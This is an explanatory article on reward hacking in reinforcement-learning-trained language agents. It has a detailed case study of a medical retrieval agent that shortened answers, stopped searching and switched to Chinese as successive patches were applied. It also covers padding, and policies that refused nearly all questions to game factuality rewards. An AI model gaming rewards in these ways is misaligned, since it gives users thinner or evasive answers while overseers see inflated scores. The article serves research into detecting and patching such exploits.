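# Reward hacking and successive exploit patching in language agents trained by reinforcement learning

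## How reward trains a language agent, and what counts as reward hacking

Reward hacking occurs when a system raises its training score without improving the intended result, or while making it worse. It arises in reinforcement learning, where a system makes many attempts, receives a numerical reward for each, and shifts towards whatever earned higher rewards. The reward is a proxy for something the designers care about but cannot measure directly, such as whether a medical answer is sound. Training can push the system towards higher rewards even when they do not reflect better results.

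Language agents, which are language models that can also use tools, now learn much of their behaviour through reinforcement learning. When developers notice that an agent has picked up a shortcut (an exploit), they usually respond with a patch, such as a penalty or an extra line in the instructions. Training resumes, and sometimes a different exploit appears.

### What a language agent does

A language model writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the program running the model draws one of them. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes this process in the terms of reinforcement learning. The model is the policy, each token is an action, and the reward typically arrives only when the response is complete.

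The model becomes an agent when some of the text it writes triggers a tool. *Search-R1* (Jin, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) gives a simple example, a model trained to answer factual questions using a search engine. The model first writes some reasoning. If it lacks a fact, it writes a query between two search tags. The surrounding program then pauses generation, runs the query, inserts the results and lets the model continue. The loop ends when the model writes an answer between answer tags or reaches its limit on actions. One complete attempt, including the reasoning, queries, results and answer, is called a rollout.

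### One training step

The agent receives a reward for its whole attempt, not the correct next token at each step. Yang and colleagues distinguish three sources of this reward: a reward model trained on labelled preferences, a fixed rule, and a language model that grades the answer (a judge). Jin and colleagues used a rule that rewards the agent only if its final answer matches the reference string, regardless of how many searches it made or what it wrote before answering.

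Much recent work turns such verdicts into learning with Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. The standard method before it trained a second network, often about as large as the policy, to estimate how much reward to expect. GRPO drops that network and compares rollouts with one another. For each prompt in a batch, the current policy produces a group of rollouts (64 in *DeepSeekMath*; other projects use 8 or 16), the reward function scores each one, and the program computes an advantage:

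advantage = (reward − mean reward of the group) ÷ standard deviation of the group's rewards

As a hypothetical example, suppose the reward is the share of an answer's claims that the retrieved documents support, and the policy produces four rollouts for a question about a drug.

| Rollout | Claims supported | Reward | Reward minus mean | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One cautious sentence | 1 of 1 | 1.0 | +0.4 | +1.41 |
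| Full answer | 3 of 5 | 0.6 | 0 | 0 |
| Another full answer | 3 of 5 | 0.6 | 0 | 0 |
| Poor full answer | 1 of 5 | 0.2 | −0.4 | −1.41 |

The mean is 0.6 and the standard deviation is about 0.28. The update raises the probability of tokens in rollouts with a positive advantage and lowers it for tokens in rollouts with a negative one. Every token in a rollout gets the same advantage, so a useless habit in a high-scoring rollout also becomes more likely. Jin and colleagues exclude the pasted search results from the update because the model did not write them. In this group, the cautious sentence becomes more likely, while the two decent full answers have zero advantage and contribute nothing to the update.

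Two things normally limit the size of an update. One is a penalty for drifting away from a reference copy of the model, which some projects leave out. The other is clipping, which removes the incentive to change a token's probability beyond a set ratio, often 20 per cent. *DAPO* (2025), an open training recipe from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, points out that clipping restricts rare tokens most. A token at probability 0.01 can rise only to 0.012, while one at 0.9 can rise all the way to 1. A rare exploit therefore needs repeated reinforcement, but not very much, since a token that started at 0.01 and reached the limit in every round would pass 0.5 after 22 rounds.

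### What gets reinforced

If a third full answer worth 0.6 replaces the cautious sentence in the table, the mean falls to 0.5 and each of the three full answers now has an advantage of +0.58. The reward function and the policy's other outputs are unchanged, so this shift comes only from what the answers are compared with. *COPO* (2025) describes GRPO as making samples above the group average more likely and those below it less likely. Training can therefore strengthen a behaviour only if the policy produces it at least occasionally and it scores above the group average for the same prompt. *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (Lyu, Zhao and Qin, 2026) states the same conditions for flaws in a judge, where a pattern gains on average only if the judge accepts it more often than the mean of its group.

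How far a rollout scores above the group average also matters. When the reward is either accept or reject, an accepted rollout gets a larger advantage the rarer acceptance is. By Lyu and colleagues' formula, in a group of eight, a lone accepted rollout has an advantage of 2.47, while one of seven accepted rollouts has an advantage of only 0.35. (Their formula divides by a slightly larger form of the standard deviation than the one in the table above.) The same successful trick therefore gets about seven times the advantage when every other attempt failed as when only one other attempt did.

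If all the rewards in a group are equal, every advantage is zero and the group provides no training signal. *DAPO* treats this as an efficiency problem. It keeps sampling until the batch holds only prompts with some right and some wrong answers, and adding this step raised accuracy on a competition mathematics test from 42 to 50 per cent. The advantages are also zero once a policy uses the same accepted shortcut in every rollout, so the reward does not move it back towards doing the task as intended.

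### Proxy reward and reward hacking

The score used in training is a proxy reward, a stand-in for the result that designers want. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian et al., 2026) describes this proxy as a compression. Many different outputs map to one score, so a valid proof and a fabricated one may earn the same reward. The information lost depends on how the score is produced. A reward model learns to favor the tone and formatting its raters liked, a judge's scores reflect its own biases, and a rule that checks final answers ignores how the agent reached them. Exploits therefore range from surface features, such as length or flattery, to tampering with the tests.

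Reward hacking has more than one formal definition. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) calls a proxy unhackable if raising the expected proxy reward can never lower the expected true reward. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) defines hacking as occurring when a policy optimised for the proxy ends up with lower true reward than the base policy. The definitions can give different results for a run in which true reward rises and then falls part of the way back while proxy reward keeps rising. The fall shows that the proxy is hackable under the first definition, but no hacking has occurred under the second because the final policy still has higher true reward than the base policy.

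Both definitions require results to get worse. This is a little too strict for studying patches, because an agent may learn to gain reward by padding its answers without changing their substance. The wording at the start, "no better, or worse", includes that case.

Hacking also differs from honest failure. An agent that searches, reasons badly and gives a wrong answer has failed, but a low reward trains against the failure. The problem arises when the wrong answer is rewarded. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (Moya, Thornley and Lin, 2026) sorts responses into correct ones, rejected ones, and hacks, which are wrong responses that a verifier (an automated check that accepts or rejects) accepts. The classification ignores effort, so an earnest mistake that the verifier accepts counts as a hack, just as a mere trick does. For training purposes this seems right, since the reward reinforces both. The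 analysis assumes that the verifier never rejects a correct response, but in practice this happens. *DAPO* reports that penalising responses that exceeded the length limit also punished sound reasoning, and that leaving them out of the update instead raised accuracy from 30 to 36 per cent.

Saving effort is not always reward hacking. Jin and colleagues' prompt allows the agent to answer directly when it needs no outside knowledge. If the agent stops searching for facts that it reliably gets right, it has found a more efficient solution, which is acceptable. If its answers get worse, or if the designers wanted every claim to rest on retrieved evidence, the same drop in searches is a hack. Counting searches or words is therefore not enough to identify a hack, and someone also has to check whether the agent still does what the designers intended.

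### The usual sign

Developers look for reward hacking by checking whether the proxy reward keeps rising while an independent measure of the result falls. Moya and colleagues deliberately produced an extreme case. A small language model had to replace a string of digits according to rules, but the verifier checked only the last two digits, and each prompt contained a hint with the correct ending but a wrong beginning. The researchers first fine-tuned the model on a mixture of correct, hacked and rejected responses, then ran 20 rounds of GRPO. On test prompts, the verifier accepted 99.4 per cent of the answers, but only 2.2 per cent were correct. The experiment provides little evidence of how often hacking occurs, because the researchers planted the exploit and taught it to the model.

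Moya and colleagues prove that if the verifier is the only source of information about correctness, the full record of a training run (prompts, responses, scores, even gradients) looks statistically the same whether all the accepted answers are correct or some are wrong. Evidence of hacking therefore has to come from people reading rollouts, a held-out test, or a second checker whose verdicts don't affect the reward. People can rarely read every response, since even a modest run like those of Lyu and colleagues generates 76,800. Lyu and colleagues used a second checker, a rule that compares the policy's answers with reference solutions, and confirmed by hand that it was right in 195 of 200 cases.

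The sign is still imperfect. It misses padding that doesn't change the substance, because the independent measure stays the same. The independent measure is usually a proxy too, though one that training has not optimized.

### Four kinds of patch

Once developers have identified an exploit, they have roughly four ways to act against it:

- A penalty term subtracts reward whenever the exploit appears.
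- A rule-based filter rejects outputs that match a known pattern, or drops them from the update.
- An instruction in the prompt directs the policy to avoid the exploit, or the judge to reject it.
- An environment repair changes the task, tools or test data so that the shortcut stops working.

Projects often combine these remedies. *Reinforcement Learning for Evidence-Seeking Diagnostic Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2026) describes models that appended rare diseases to every case, and a verifier that favoured diagnoses vague enough to match many diseases. It adds a penalty for hacking and revises the verifier's prompt to include related but wrong diagnoses from the original case. An answer that matches most of these counts as too vague. Lyu and colleagues used a rule-based filter to reject one known pattern in four of their runs. *DAPO* rewrote mathematics problems so that every answer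 is an integer, which a simple rule is unlikely to misread. This resembles an environment repair, though it targeted parsing errors rather than an exploit.

A patch that instructs the policy mainly changes how often it tries the exploit, while a penalty or a filter changes the reward the exploit receives. A penalty must be large enough to bring the exploit's score below the group mean. Subtracting 0.5 from the cautious sentence in the table puts it below the two decent answers, but its advantage is still +0.15, so training continues to reinforce it. Subtracting 0.8 lowers its advantage to −1 and raises that of the two decent answers to +1, so training discourages the cautious sentence and reinforces those answers.

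It has done so, however, because a full answer was the next best answer in the group. If one of those two answers had been a second shortcut worth 0.9, the larger penalty would have given that shortcut the largest advantage, +1.44. Something like this seems to have happened to the medical agent in *What Makes a Medical Checker Trainable?* (Ji, Kwak and colleagues, 2026). As each countermeasure closed one shortcut and exposed another, the agent went from very short answers to skipped searches to answers in a language other than English. Wang and colleagues argue that ad-hoc patches are insufficient in general, and Skalse and colleagues' proof that unhackable proxies are scarce also suggests this. But a proof about all possible policies may overstate the problem for an actual policy, which tries only a limited range of behaviour, and a patch needs to beat only the shortcuts that the policy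 really produces. Does a sequence of patches converge on the intended behaviour, or does it just move the agent from one exploit to the next?

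## A medical retrieval agent that found three shortcuts in turn

In May 2026, Ji and colleagues at the University of Pittsburgh reported a study of what kind of automatic fact-checker makes a usable reward for medical question answering. When they tried the strongest one, their agent found a series of shortcuts, which they patched in turn. They recorded each shortcut, the fix, and what the agent did next.

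### The agent and its four checkers

Ji and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an open language model with about seven billion parameters, using a set-up built on Search-R1, and gave the agent two tools. The search tool returns the five closest passages from a store of 26 million, which covers PubMed abstracts, clinical reference articles, medical textbooks and Wikipedia. The check tool splits a draft answer into separate claims and compares each with the retrieved passages. It labels a claim as supported, contradicted or, if the passages neither support nor contradict it, neutral. Early in training the agent has not yet learned to call this tool, so the program runs it automatically after each round of searching and answering.

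The agent trained on 1,513 medical questions. The main results cover 1,479 test questions in four sets, one from the same sources as the training questions and three from elsewhere. Each set has equal weight in the averages, so a set of 87 questions counts as much as one of 674. BERTScore, the main measure of quality, uses a language model's representations of words to estimate how close an answer is in meaning to a physician's reference answer. F1 measures how many words the two answers share. The support rate is the share of claims that a checker labels as supported.

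The researchers compared four checkers and changed nothing else between the main runs. "NLI" in the checkers' names stands for natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one text supports or contradicts another.

| Checker | What splits the answer into claims | What labels the claims | Support rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likelihood-NLI | Sentence breaks | Meditron-3-8B, a medical language model | 0% |
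| MedNLI-Cls | Sentence breaks | PubMedBERT, a small classifier trained on clinical sentence pairs | 54.0% |
| Hybrid | GPT-4o-mini, a commercial OpenAI model | Meditron-3-8B | 75.8% |
| GPT-NLI | GPT-4o-mini | GPT-4o-mini, with a prompt that penalises neutral verdicts | 86.1% |

Ji and colleagues call a signal moderate when the support rate is below roughly 60 per cent and strong when it is above 75 per cent. MedNLI-Cls is their moderate checker and GPT-NLI is their strong one.

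Likelihood-NLI provided almost no reward signal. For each claim, the program compares the probabilities Meditron assigns to the three labels and picks the most likely one. The result was neutral for 97 to 99 per cent of claims, whatever the evidence. The researchers call this signal collapse. When the checker's scores are equal across a group, only the rest of the reward trains the policy. A conventional accuracy test does little to reveal this problem. In the researchers' earlier work on *MedRAGChecker* (2026), a tool for evaluating finished answers, a distilled version of Meditron labelled 81.2 per cent of claims correctly. MedNLI-Cls scored only slightly higher on its own test, at 84.1 per cent.

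Ji and colleagues traced the collapse by repairing one part at a time. The program had been cutting the retrieved passages to 256 tokens, which left a sentence or two. Allowing 768 tokens raised the support rate from 0 to 35.7 per cent. When GPT-4o-mini also split the answer into claims, the rate reached only 37.5 per cent, and when it labelled them too, the rate rose to between 65.6 and 77.5 per cent. They attribute the collapse to the use of label probabilities, which does seem to account for much of it. But over a third of the claims were marked as supported once the checker received more of the evidence, so part of the collapse was an ordinary truncation fault.

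Despite the collapse, the agent trained with Likelihood-NLI still reached a BERTScore of 0.599, against 0.538 for the untrained model, and GPT-4o-mini later judged 80.1 per cent of its claims to be supported. The researchers attribute the gain to format. With the automatic check in place, the agent put a readable answer between its answer tags 98.9 per cent of the time, against 58.6 per cent for an agent that only searched.

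### How the reward works

Each rollout earned

R = r_base × (1 + αφ) + P_fmt

with α set to 1 in the main runs.

The base reward, r_base, runs from 0 to 1. Exact match with the reference answer accounts for 58.3 per cent of it, F1 for 25 per cent, and a length score for 16.7 per cent. The length score is 0.5 for answers under 20 characters, then rises steadily and reaches its maximum at 80 characters, roughly one sentence.

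To compute φ, the program assigns +1 to each claim the checker finds supported, 0 to each neutral claim and −1.5 to each contradicted one. It multiplies each value by the checker's confidence in its verdict and averages over all the claims. P_fmt subtracts 0.5 if the answer tags are missing and 0.3 if the answer is shorter than 50 characters. P_fmt is the patch for the first shortcut, so the unpatched run did not include it.

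Take an invented pair of answers with the same r_base, and let the checker be 90 per cent confident in every verdict. One answer makes a single supported claim, so φ is 0.9. The other makes five claims, of which three are supported, one is neutral and one is contradicted:

φ = (3 × 0.9 + 0 − 1.5 × 0.9) ÷ 5 = 0.27

The multiplier on the base reward is 1.9 for the short answer and 1.27 for the long one. The short answer therefore receives about 50% more reward, even though the long one contains three times as many supported claims.

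Ji and colleagues state that φ stays between −1 and 1, but their formula doesn't guarantee it. A single contradicted claim at full confidence gives −1.5. They also write that full contradiction brings the reward to zero, which would be true if the program cut φ off at −1, but they give no such rule. Without the cut-off, the multiplier in this case would be −0.5, and an answer closer to the reference would score worse than one further away. With it, one-claim answers get a slight extra advantage, because the cut-off limits the loss on a lone contradicted claim while a contradicted claim among several still counts at −1.5. (They give the lowest possible reward as −1.5, which neither version produces.)

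A more serious problem is that r_base does not fall to zero when the answer is wrong. The researchers multiplied rather than added so that checker approval could not make up for a wrong answer. This is a correctness gate, a rule under which points for good behaviour count only as far as the answer is correct, and it fails if wrong answers still earn a base score. The length score doesn't depend on correctness, so any answer of 80 characters keeps an r_base of at least 0.167. Good answers do not get much more. Exact matches must be very rare because the references run to more than 500 characters, and F1 averaged about 0.2 in these experiments. An ordinary answer would then have an r_base of about 0.22, three-quarters of it for length.

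With these numbers, the five-claim answer above would earn 0.28. A one-claim answer that the checker accepts would earn 0.32, even if it shared no words with the reference. The gate was mostly open, and most of the difference in reward between rollouts came from the checker's verdicts.

### Three shortcuts and four patches

The table follows the researchers' own summary of the sequence.

| In force | What the agent did | Patch |
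|---|---|---|
| Strong checker only | Average answer length fell from 394 to 130 characters | Penalty for missing tags or answers under 50 characters |
| + format penalty | 98% of answers involved no search | Bonus of 0.1 for searching |
| + search bonus | 96.6% searched, but length fell from 216 to 141 characters | Triage, a budget of searches, checks and turns for each question |
| + triage | 64.4% of answers were in Chinese | Instruction to respond in English, then retraining |
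| + English instruction | No Chinese answers | None |

Asked whether eating psoriasis flakes could cause prion disease, the agent gave one of its ultra-short answers: "It may not lead to prion disease, but avoid eating psoriasis flakes." The checker found one claim in this answer and labelled it as supported. Ji and colleagues say the answers shrank because fewer claims mean fewer contradictions. This is true, but fewer claims also mean fewer supported ones, and φ is an average. If every claim had the same chance of passing, dropping four out of five would leave the expected φ about the same. The gain here came from the agent keeping the claims that were likely to pass and dropping the others.

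With the format penalty, the average answer length recovered from 130 to 216 characters. It is unclear why, since the penalty applies only to answers under 50 characters. Many answers may have been that short, and the penalty of 0.3 would have cancelled most or all of their reward, because a whole answer typically earned about that much. Some of the recovery may also have been chance. The researchers report neither the spread of lengths nor a repeat of the run.

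With the penalty in place, the agent stopped searching in 98 per cent of cases. Ji and colleagues describe it as answering from the knowledge in its own weights, but they do not show why this earned more, and the formula does not readily explain it. Their evaluation counts claims as unsupported when there are no passages to compare them with. If training did the same, an agent that never searched would have forfeited any reward the checker could add. GPT-4o-mini, which was instructed to avoid neutral verdicts, may have accepted plausible claims without a passage to check them against. Or searches may sometimes have returned passages that contradicted the answer. Ji and colleagues do not report separate verdicts for rollouts with and without a search, which would help to decide between these explanations.

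A bonus of 0.1, about a quarter of what a well-supported short answer would earn on the figures above, restored searching almost completely. Answers then shrank again, to 141 characters, despite the format penalty, which had never been large enough to discourage answers of that length. Once the agent was retrieving passages again, those passages could contradict its claims, so leaving out doubtful ones may have become worthwhile again.

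The next patch was triage, which the researchers list as the countermeasure to the second round of short answers. Triage sorts questions into easy, medium and hard by surface features such as length, clinical keywords and the number of question marks. It allows one search, one check and three turns for an easy question, and four searches, three checks and seven turns for a hard one. It moves a question up a level if a search fails or the checker finds too many contradictions. The researchers do not explain how a budget would lengthen an answer, and they give no answer length for the run that used triage. They report that 64.4 per cent of the answers in that run were in Chinese, although the training data were in English.

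They argue that Qwen2.5 could easily switch to Chinese because it had learned from a great deal of Chinese text, and that Chinese answers escaped contradiction because the checker's prompt assumed English. They also say that Chinese text earned a comparable F1 reward, which is doubtful because a Chinese answer shares almost no words with an English reference. But on the figures above, losing all the F1 credit would have lowered r_base only from 0.22 to 0.167, and a modestly better checker score would have offset that. No measurement shows whether Chinese answers did get better checker scores. GPT-4o-mini handles Chinese well, so it may have accepted the claims, failed to assess them, or contradicted them less often.

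Ji and colleagues added "Always respond in English" to the prompt and retrained the policy from scratch. Chinese answers disappeared, and F1 over all questions was 0.203. Before the fix, the English answers had scored 0.214. The researchers take this as a sign that the agent could still do the task and was exploiting a gap in the reward, though they note that the questions it answered in English were probably easier.

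### Whether the patches exposed the later shortcuts

Ji and colleagues' plot of an unpatched run complicates their claim that each patch exposed the next shortcut. In that run, which used the strong checker, the checker's score levelled off at about step 50, answers shortened at about step 60, searches declined at about step 110, and text in other languages appeared at about step 140. The three behaviours appeared in the same order without a format penalty, a search bonus or a triage budget.

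So the agent could stop searching even without the format penalty. The shortcuts may have been accumulating regardless of the patches, each of which removed one and left the others to develop. This is plausible under GRPO because once nearly every rollout in a group is short and well supported, smaller differences between rollouts determine which ones the update reinforces.

The patches may still have changed how far the agent took each shortcut. The plot counts any rollout with even one non-English word, whereas under triage 64.4 per cent of whole answers were in Chinese. The decline in searching is also hard to reconcile with the evaluation, in which the strong-checker agent without triage averaged 0.94 searches per question. Several runs with and without each patch would show how much of the sequence the patches caused.

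The researchers call the sequence structural, meaning that ordinary limits on training could not have prevented it. They argue that clipping and the penalty for drifting from the reference model restrict the size of an update but not its direction. This is roughly right for clipping. But the drift penalty does have a direction, because it pulls the policy back towards the reference model, which presumably answered English questions in English and at normal length. The researchers gave this penalty a weight of 0.001 and report no run with a higher one. When they halved α, which weakens the checker's influence, the support rate remained high at 74.3 per cent, but they do not say whether answers still shrank or searches still stopped.

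### What the patched agent was worth

After adding the English instruction, the researchers found no further shortcuts, although they warn that others may remain undiscovered. The final agent performed about as well as one that had needed none of these patches.

| Agent | Support rate | BERTScore | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | – | 0.538 | 0.191 |
| Moderate checker | 54.0% | 0.600 | 0.215 |
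| Strong checker, unpatched | 86.1% | 0.591 | 0.184 |
| Strong checker, fully patched | 88.2% or 100% | 0.601 | 0.203 |

The price was four interventions, repeated training and a commercial model in the reward, all for a BERTScore 0.001 above that of the moderate checker, which is a free classifier small enough to run locally. (The support rate of the patched agent is 100 per cent in the text and 88.2 per cent in a table.)

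Search avoidance also seems to have survived. In the table whose figures match the patched agent, the agent averaged 0.31 searches per question, so at least 69 per cent of its answers involved no search. The search budgets cannot explain this, because they allow one search even for an easy question. The drop in searches looks like a milder form of the second shortcut, since the agent's purpose is to ground medical claims in retrieved evidence. Ji and colleagues present it as an efficiency gain because quality held up. The high support rate is also hard to interpret, because most answers were given without a retrieved passage. The search bonus may have been dropped by then, since the researchers count four interventions but name only three when they describe the final configuration.

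They conclude more broadly that a moderate signal trains a better agent than a strong one. The agent trained with the moderate checker did have the higher BERTScore on all four test sets. On MIRAGE, a set of medical questions outside the main evaluation, it made 1.2 searches per question against the other agent's 0.2, and answered 58.3 per cent correctly against 52.1. But it made no searches on a further set of 85 questions about clinical summaries.

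The difference in BERTScore, 0.009, is very small. Ji and colleagues accept that it could be noise and say they trust the order of the two agents rather than the size of the gap, but if the gap is noise, the order is too. Their other experiments suggest how large the noise might be. In one run they kept the automatic check but set α to zero, so the checker had no effect on the reward, and BERTScore was 0.576. The collapsed checker also had almost no effect on the reward, yet with the same triage budgets its agent scored 0.605. The agents in these two runs saw different verdicts during their rollouts, but the gap of 0.029 between them is still about three times the 0.009 difference used to rank the original two agents.

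The results at different values of α support the conclusion even less. At α of 0.5, 1 and 2, the moderate checker's agent scored 0.531, 0.600 and 0.545, while the strong checker's scored 0.547, 0.591 and 0.584, so the strong checker was ahead at two of the three settings. The researchers had expected the moderate checker to be robust to changes in α and the strong one to get steadily worse as α rose.

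Each of these figures comes from a single training run. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards for Small Search Agents* (2026) compares three rewards for a much smaller search agent, using three random seeds for each. Which of the top two rewards did better depended on the seed.

The gap in support rates, 54.0 against 86.1 per cent, is too large to dismiss as chance, but it is unclear which checker did the grading. Ji and colleagues say in one place that GPT-4o-mini computed the support rate, but elsewhere treat the 54.0 per cent as coming from the moderate checker itself. A separate table gives about 80 per cent for the moderate checker's agent. If each checker graded the agent it had trained, much of the gap may be due to one checker being stricter.

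No clinician assessed the answers, and the two similarity scores give conflicting results on whether the agent was reward hacking. The definition in *Correlated Proxies* requires the true result to fall below that of the base policy. The unpatched strong-checker agent did better than the untrained model on BERTScore and slightly worse on F1, so it would count as hacking by F1 but not by BERTScore. The case for calling it hacking rests mainly on behaviour. A medical agent that gives one safe sentence, or answers in a language the user didn't write in, is not doing what its designers wanted, whatever its similarity score.

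### Other policies and other rewards

The sequence did not recur on either of the other models that Ji and colleagues tried. One was Qwen3-4B, a smaller model from the same family. With the moderate checker, its support rate was 85.3 per cent, well inside the range they call strong, yet nearly all its answers had valid tags, its F1 was 0.217, and they saw no switch to Chinese. They suggest that a smaller policy can find fewer shortcuts, and leave this for later work. The result also counts against using the support rate as a warning sign, since the same checker gave very different rates on two policies and the expected problems did not follow from the higher one. But valid tags and a steady F1 are weak evidence that the first two shortcuts were absent, because the unpatched Qwen2.5 agent also had valid tags in 98.3 per cent of its answers.

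Llama-3.1-8B, from a different model family, failed in another way. Under the strong checker, only half of its answers had valid tags, and on the test set closest to the training data only 14.9 per cent did. This was probably not an exploit, because an answer without tags has a base reward of zero and loses a further 0.5.

Chen, Zhang and Cai (2026) trained the same Qwen2.5-7B model with a support-based reward in *MedAgent-R1* and reported no such sequence of shortcuts. They added safeguards before reinforcement learning began. They fine-tuned the model on 38,000 example rollouts from stronger models, keeping only those with correct answers and supported claims. Their reward gave credit for a correct answer only if every claim cited a passage that supported it, and it treated an answer without any search as unsupported. The agent searched an average of 2.8 times per question. The share of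 claims without a supporting citation fell from 16.5 per cent after fine-tuning to 4.7 per cent after reinforcement learning, averaged over three seeds. Two physicians reviewed 300 claims and agreed with the automatic grader 91.3 per cent of the time.

The agent's answers do not appear to have been reduced to a few safe claims either. Physicians had listed the claims that a good answer to each question should contain, and the agent's overlap with those lists rose from 65.1 to 82.6 on a 100-point scale. Chen and colleagues also found little change in how often search queries merely echoed the answer, how vague the claims were, or how much wording was copied from the passages. When they doubled the weight on support, however, the agent began to hedge and its accuracy dropped by about one percentage point. The two projects differ in too many ways, including the fine-tuning, the checker and the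 use of questions with fixed correct answers, to tell which safeguard mattered. But the comparison does show that a support-based reward on this base model need not lead to the shortcuts that the Pittsburgh group encountered.

In *Beyond Correctness* (2025), adding rewards for faithful reasoning to Search-R1 likewise improved both faithfulness and accuracy. *EvidenceRL* (Tamo, Lu and colleagues, 2026) used a support-based reward in a task that left much less room for the first two shortcuts. In its medical experiments, the program supplied the evidence, so the model had no search to skip, and the model had to produce five ranked diagnoses with reasoning in a fixed format. For a three-billion-parameter Llama model, the diagnostic score rose from 37.0 to 54.5, and the score for agreement with the evidence rose from 47.6 to 78.2.

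## Very short answers, and the return of padding

The medical agent's first shortcut was to give very short answers, and the 50-character penalty only partly corrected this. Other projects have had the same problem, and some of their fixes led agents to pad answers with material nobody asked for. Both problems come from how a reward counts claims.

### Precision, recall and length

Precision is the share of an answer's claims that are correct. Recall is the share of the desired content that the answer covers. Designers often measure recall against a rubric, which lists the points a good answer should contain, but some rewards use the number of correct claims instead.

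Suppose a rubric for a question about a drug's side effects has eight points. The policy's full answer makes eight claims, of which six are correct and cover one point each. The table compares this answer with a trimmed version that keeps only the surest claim and a padded version that adds twelve true statements about the disease in general. The combined score is the harmonic mean of recall and a stricter precision, which credits a claim only if it is correct and in the rubric.

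| Version | Claims | Precision | Correct claims | Combined score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trimmed | 1 | 1.00 | 1 | 0.22 |
| Full | 8 | 0.75 | 6 | 0.75 |
| Padded | 20 | 0.90 | 18 | 0.43 |

The trimmed version ranks first on precision, and the padded version ranks first on claim count. The full answer ranks first only on the combined score. On recall alone, the full and padded versions tie at 0.75, but longer answers score higher on average because an extra sentence may cover another point and can't remove one already covered.

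The padded version also has higher precision than the full answer. A policy can raise its precision by dropping doubtful claims or by adding safe ones, so rewarding precision can lead to very short answers or to padding.

### When every claim must be right

Some rewards are stricter than precision and favour short answers even when all claims are equally reliable. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Reliability across Short and Long-Form QA via Reinforcement Learning*, trained two small models, MiMo-7B and Qwen3-4B. For long answers, the reward was 1 if a judge found every claim supported and 0 otherwise. If each claim independently has a 95 per cent chance of passing, a one-claim answer passes 95 per cent of the time, a five-claim answer 77 per cent and a fourteen-claim answer 49 per cent.

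The reward also subtracted 0.2 from a bare answer, 0.1 from one with some extra detail and nothing from a rich one. On the same assumptions, a bare one-claim answer would earn 0.75 on average. A rich answer with five claims would earn slightly more, 0.77, but one with fourteen would still earn only 0.49. The penalty was therefore large enough to discourage one-claim answers but too small to protect long ones. Both models did shorten their answers, as these before-and-after figures show:

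| Benchmark | Claims, MiMo-7B | Claims, Qwen3-4B | Fully correct, MiMo-7B | Fully correct, Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facts Grounding (questions about a supplied document) | 14.2 → 5.4 | 8.5 → 4.2 | 35% → 79% | 47% → 79% |
| FactScore (biographies) | 19.7 → 11.3 | 16.6 → 8.0 | 1% → 10% | 5% → 44% |
| LongFact (open questions) | 23.3 → 15.9 | 22.6 → 14.7 | 32% → 52% | 38% → 73% |

The designers wanted some of this, since a policy should drop claims it cannot support. But Wang and colleagues describe overly brief or uninformative answers as a common failure in their experiments, and they call it reward hacking. The accuracy figures also overstate the result, because the evaluation counts an answer with no claims as correct. Human readers found that the trained Qwen3-4B refused about 30 per cent of the biography questions, so refusals may account for much of the 44 per cent.

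The researchers tried two other ways to encourage detail. In one, a judge compared each answer with one from the model before reinforcement learning and gave a point if it found the new answer more informative, regardless of accuracy. The number of claims hardly rose. The researchers suspect that the judge kept choosing the shorter new answers because the older ones contained so many errors, even though it was meant to ignore accuracy.

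The other remedy rewarded the ratio of claims in the new answer to claims in the old one, up to a maximum of 1. Answers grew longer late in training, but accuracy on all three benchmarks was lower than with any other penalty the researchers compared. This is not surprising, because the ratio gives as much credit for a false claim as for a true one. The researchers also tried ordinary precision in place of the all-or-nothing rule and found slightly better accuracy per claim. They don't report how many claims those answers contained, so it is hard to tell how much of the shortening came from the stricter rule.

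A refusal is the extreme case of a short answer. In *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*, Amatya, Setty and colleagues (2026) retrained models with five published factuality methods. One of them, KnowRL, gives 2 points for a correct short answer, 1 for declining and −1 for a wrong answer. An attempt that is right with probability p scores 3p − 1 on average, so declining scores higher whenever p is below two-thirds. In four runs, refusals rose to between 97 and 100 per cent. Wang and colleagues' rule for short questions instead gives 1, 0.1 and 0 points for the same three outcomes, so declining scores higher only when p is below 0.1.

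Training with KnowRL's reward does not always lead to the collapse. In a fifth run, Amatya and colleagues first fine-tuned the model on examples and used the lower learning rate given in the KnowRL paper, and refusals stayed at about 0.2 per cent. They also tested the model that KnowRL's developers released. Its score on 500 short factual questions rose from 2.0 per cent before training to 5.7 per cent after, but the score excludes refusals. After training, the model declined 93 per cent of the questions, and its number of correct answers fell from nine to two.

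### Adding detail, then relevance

Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, tested a reward with and without each of its terms. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to give long factual answers without a search tool. A program called VeriScore extracted the checkable claims from each answer and compared them with web search results. The full reward was

R = F ÷ (T + 1) + λ × log(1 + F) + μ × relevance

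where F is the number of supported claims and T is the total number of claims. Relevance is 1 if a judge prefers the answer to one from the original model, and 0 otherwise. An answer in the wrong format gets −1.

The win rate in the table is the share of comparisons in which GPT-4o, a larger model that was not used in the training reward, chose the trained model's answer over the original model's. All figures are averages over six benchmarks.

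| Reward | Precision | Supported claims | Unsupported claims | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 45.0% | 23.5 | 22.1 | 50.0% |
| Precision alone | 69.7% | 30.0 | 10.1 | 43.5% |
| Precision + detail (λ = 0.01) | 74.5% | 38.3 | 10.5 | 36.9% |
| Precision + relevance | 68.1% | 29.0 | 10.8 | 54.4% |
| All three (λ = 0.01) | 67.1% | 32.8 | 12.8 | 51.8% |
| All three (λ = 0.1) | 67.0% | 44.2 | 17.0 | 45.7% |

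In their introduction, Chen and colleagues write that rewarding factuality alone led to much shorter and less detailed answers. In the table, however, rewarding precision alone raised the number of supported claims from 23.5 to 30.0. Part of the explanation may be the 1 that the researchers added to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero. It lowers the reward for very short answers, so an answer with a single correct claim gets a reward of only 0.5, while one with ten correct claims gets 0.91.

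The fall in the win rate to 43.5 per cent suggests that some of the additional claims were padding. In an obvious case of padding from early experiments, the model answered a question about who Leon Wildes was by saying he was an immigration attorney and then listing many correct facts about immigration law.

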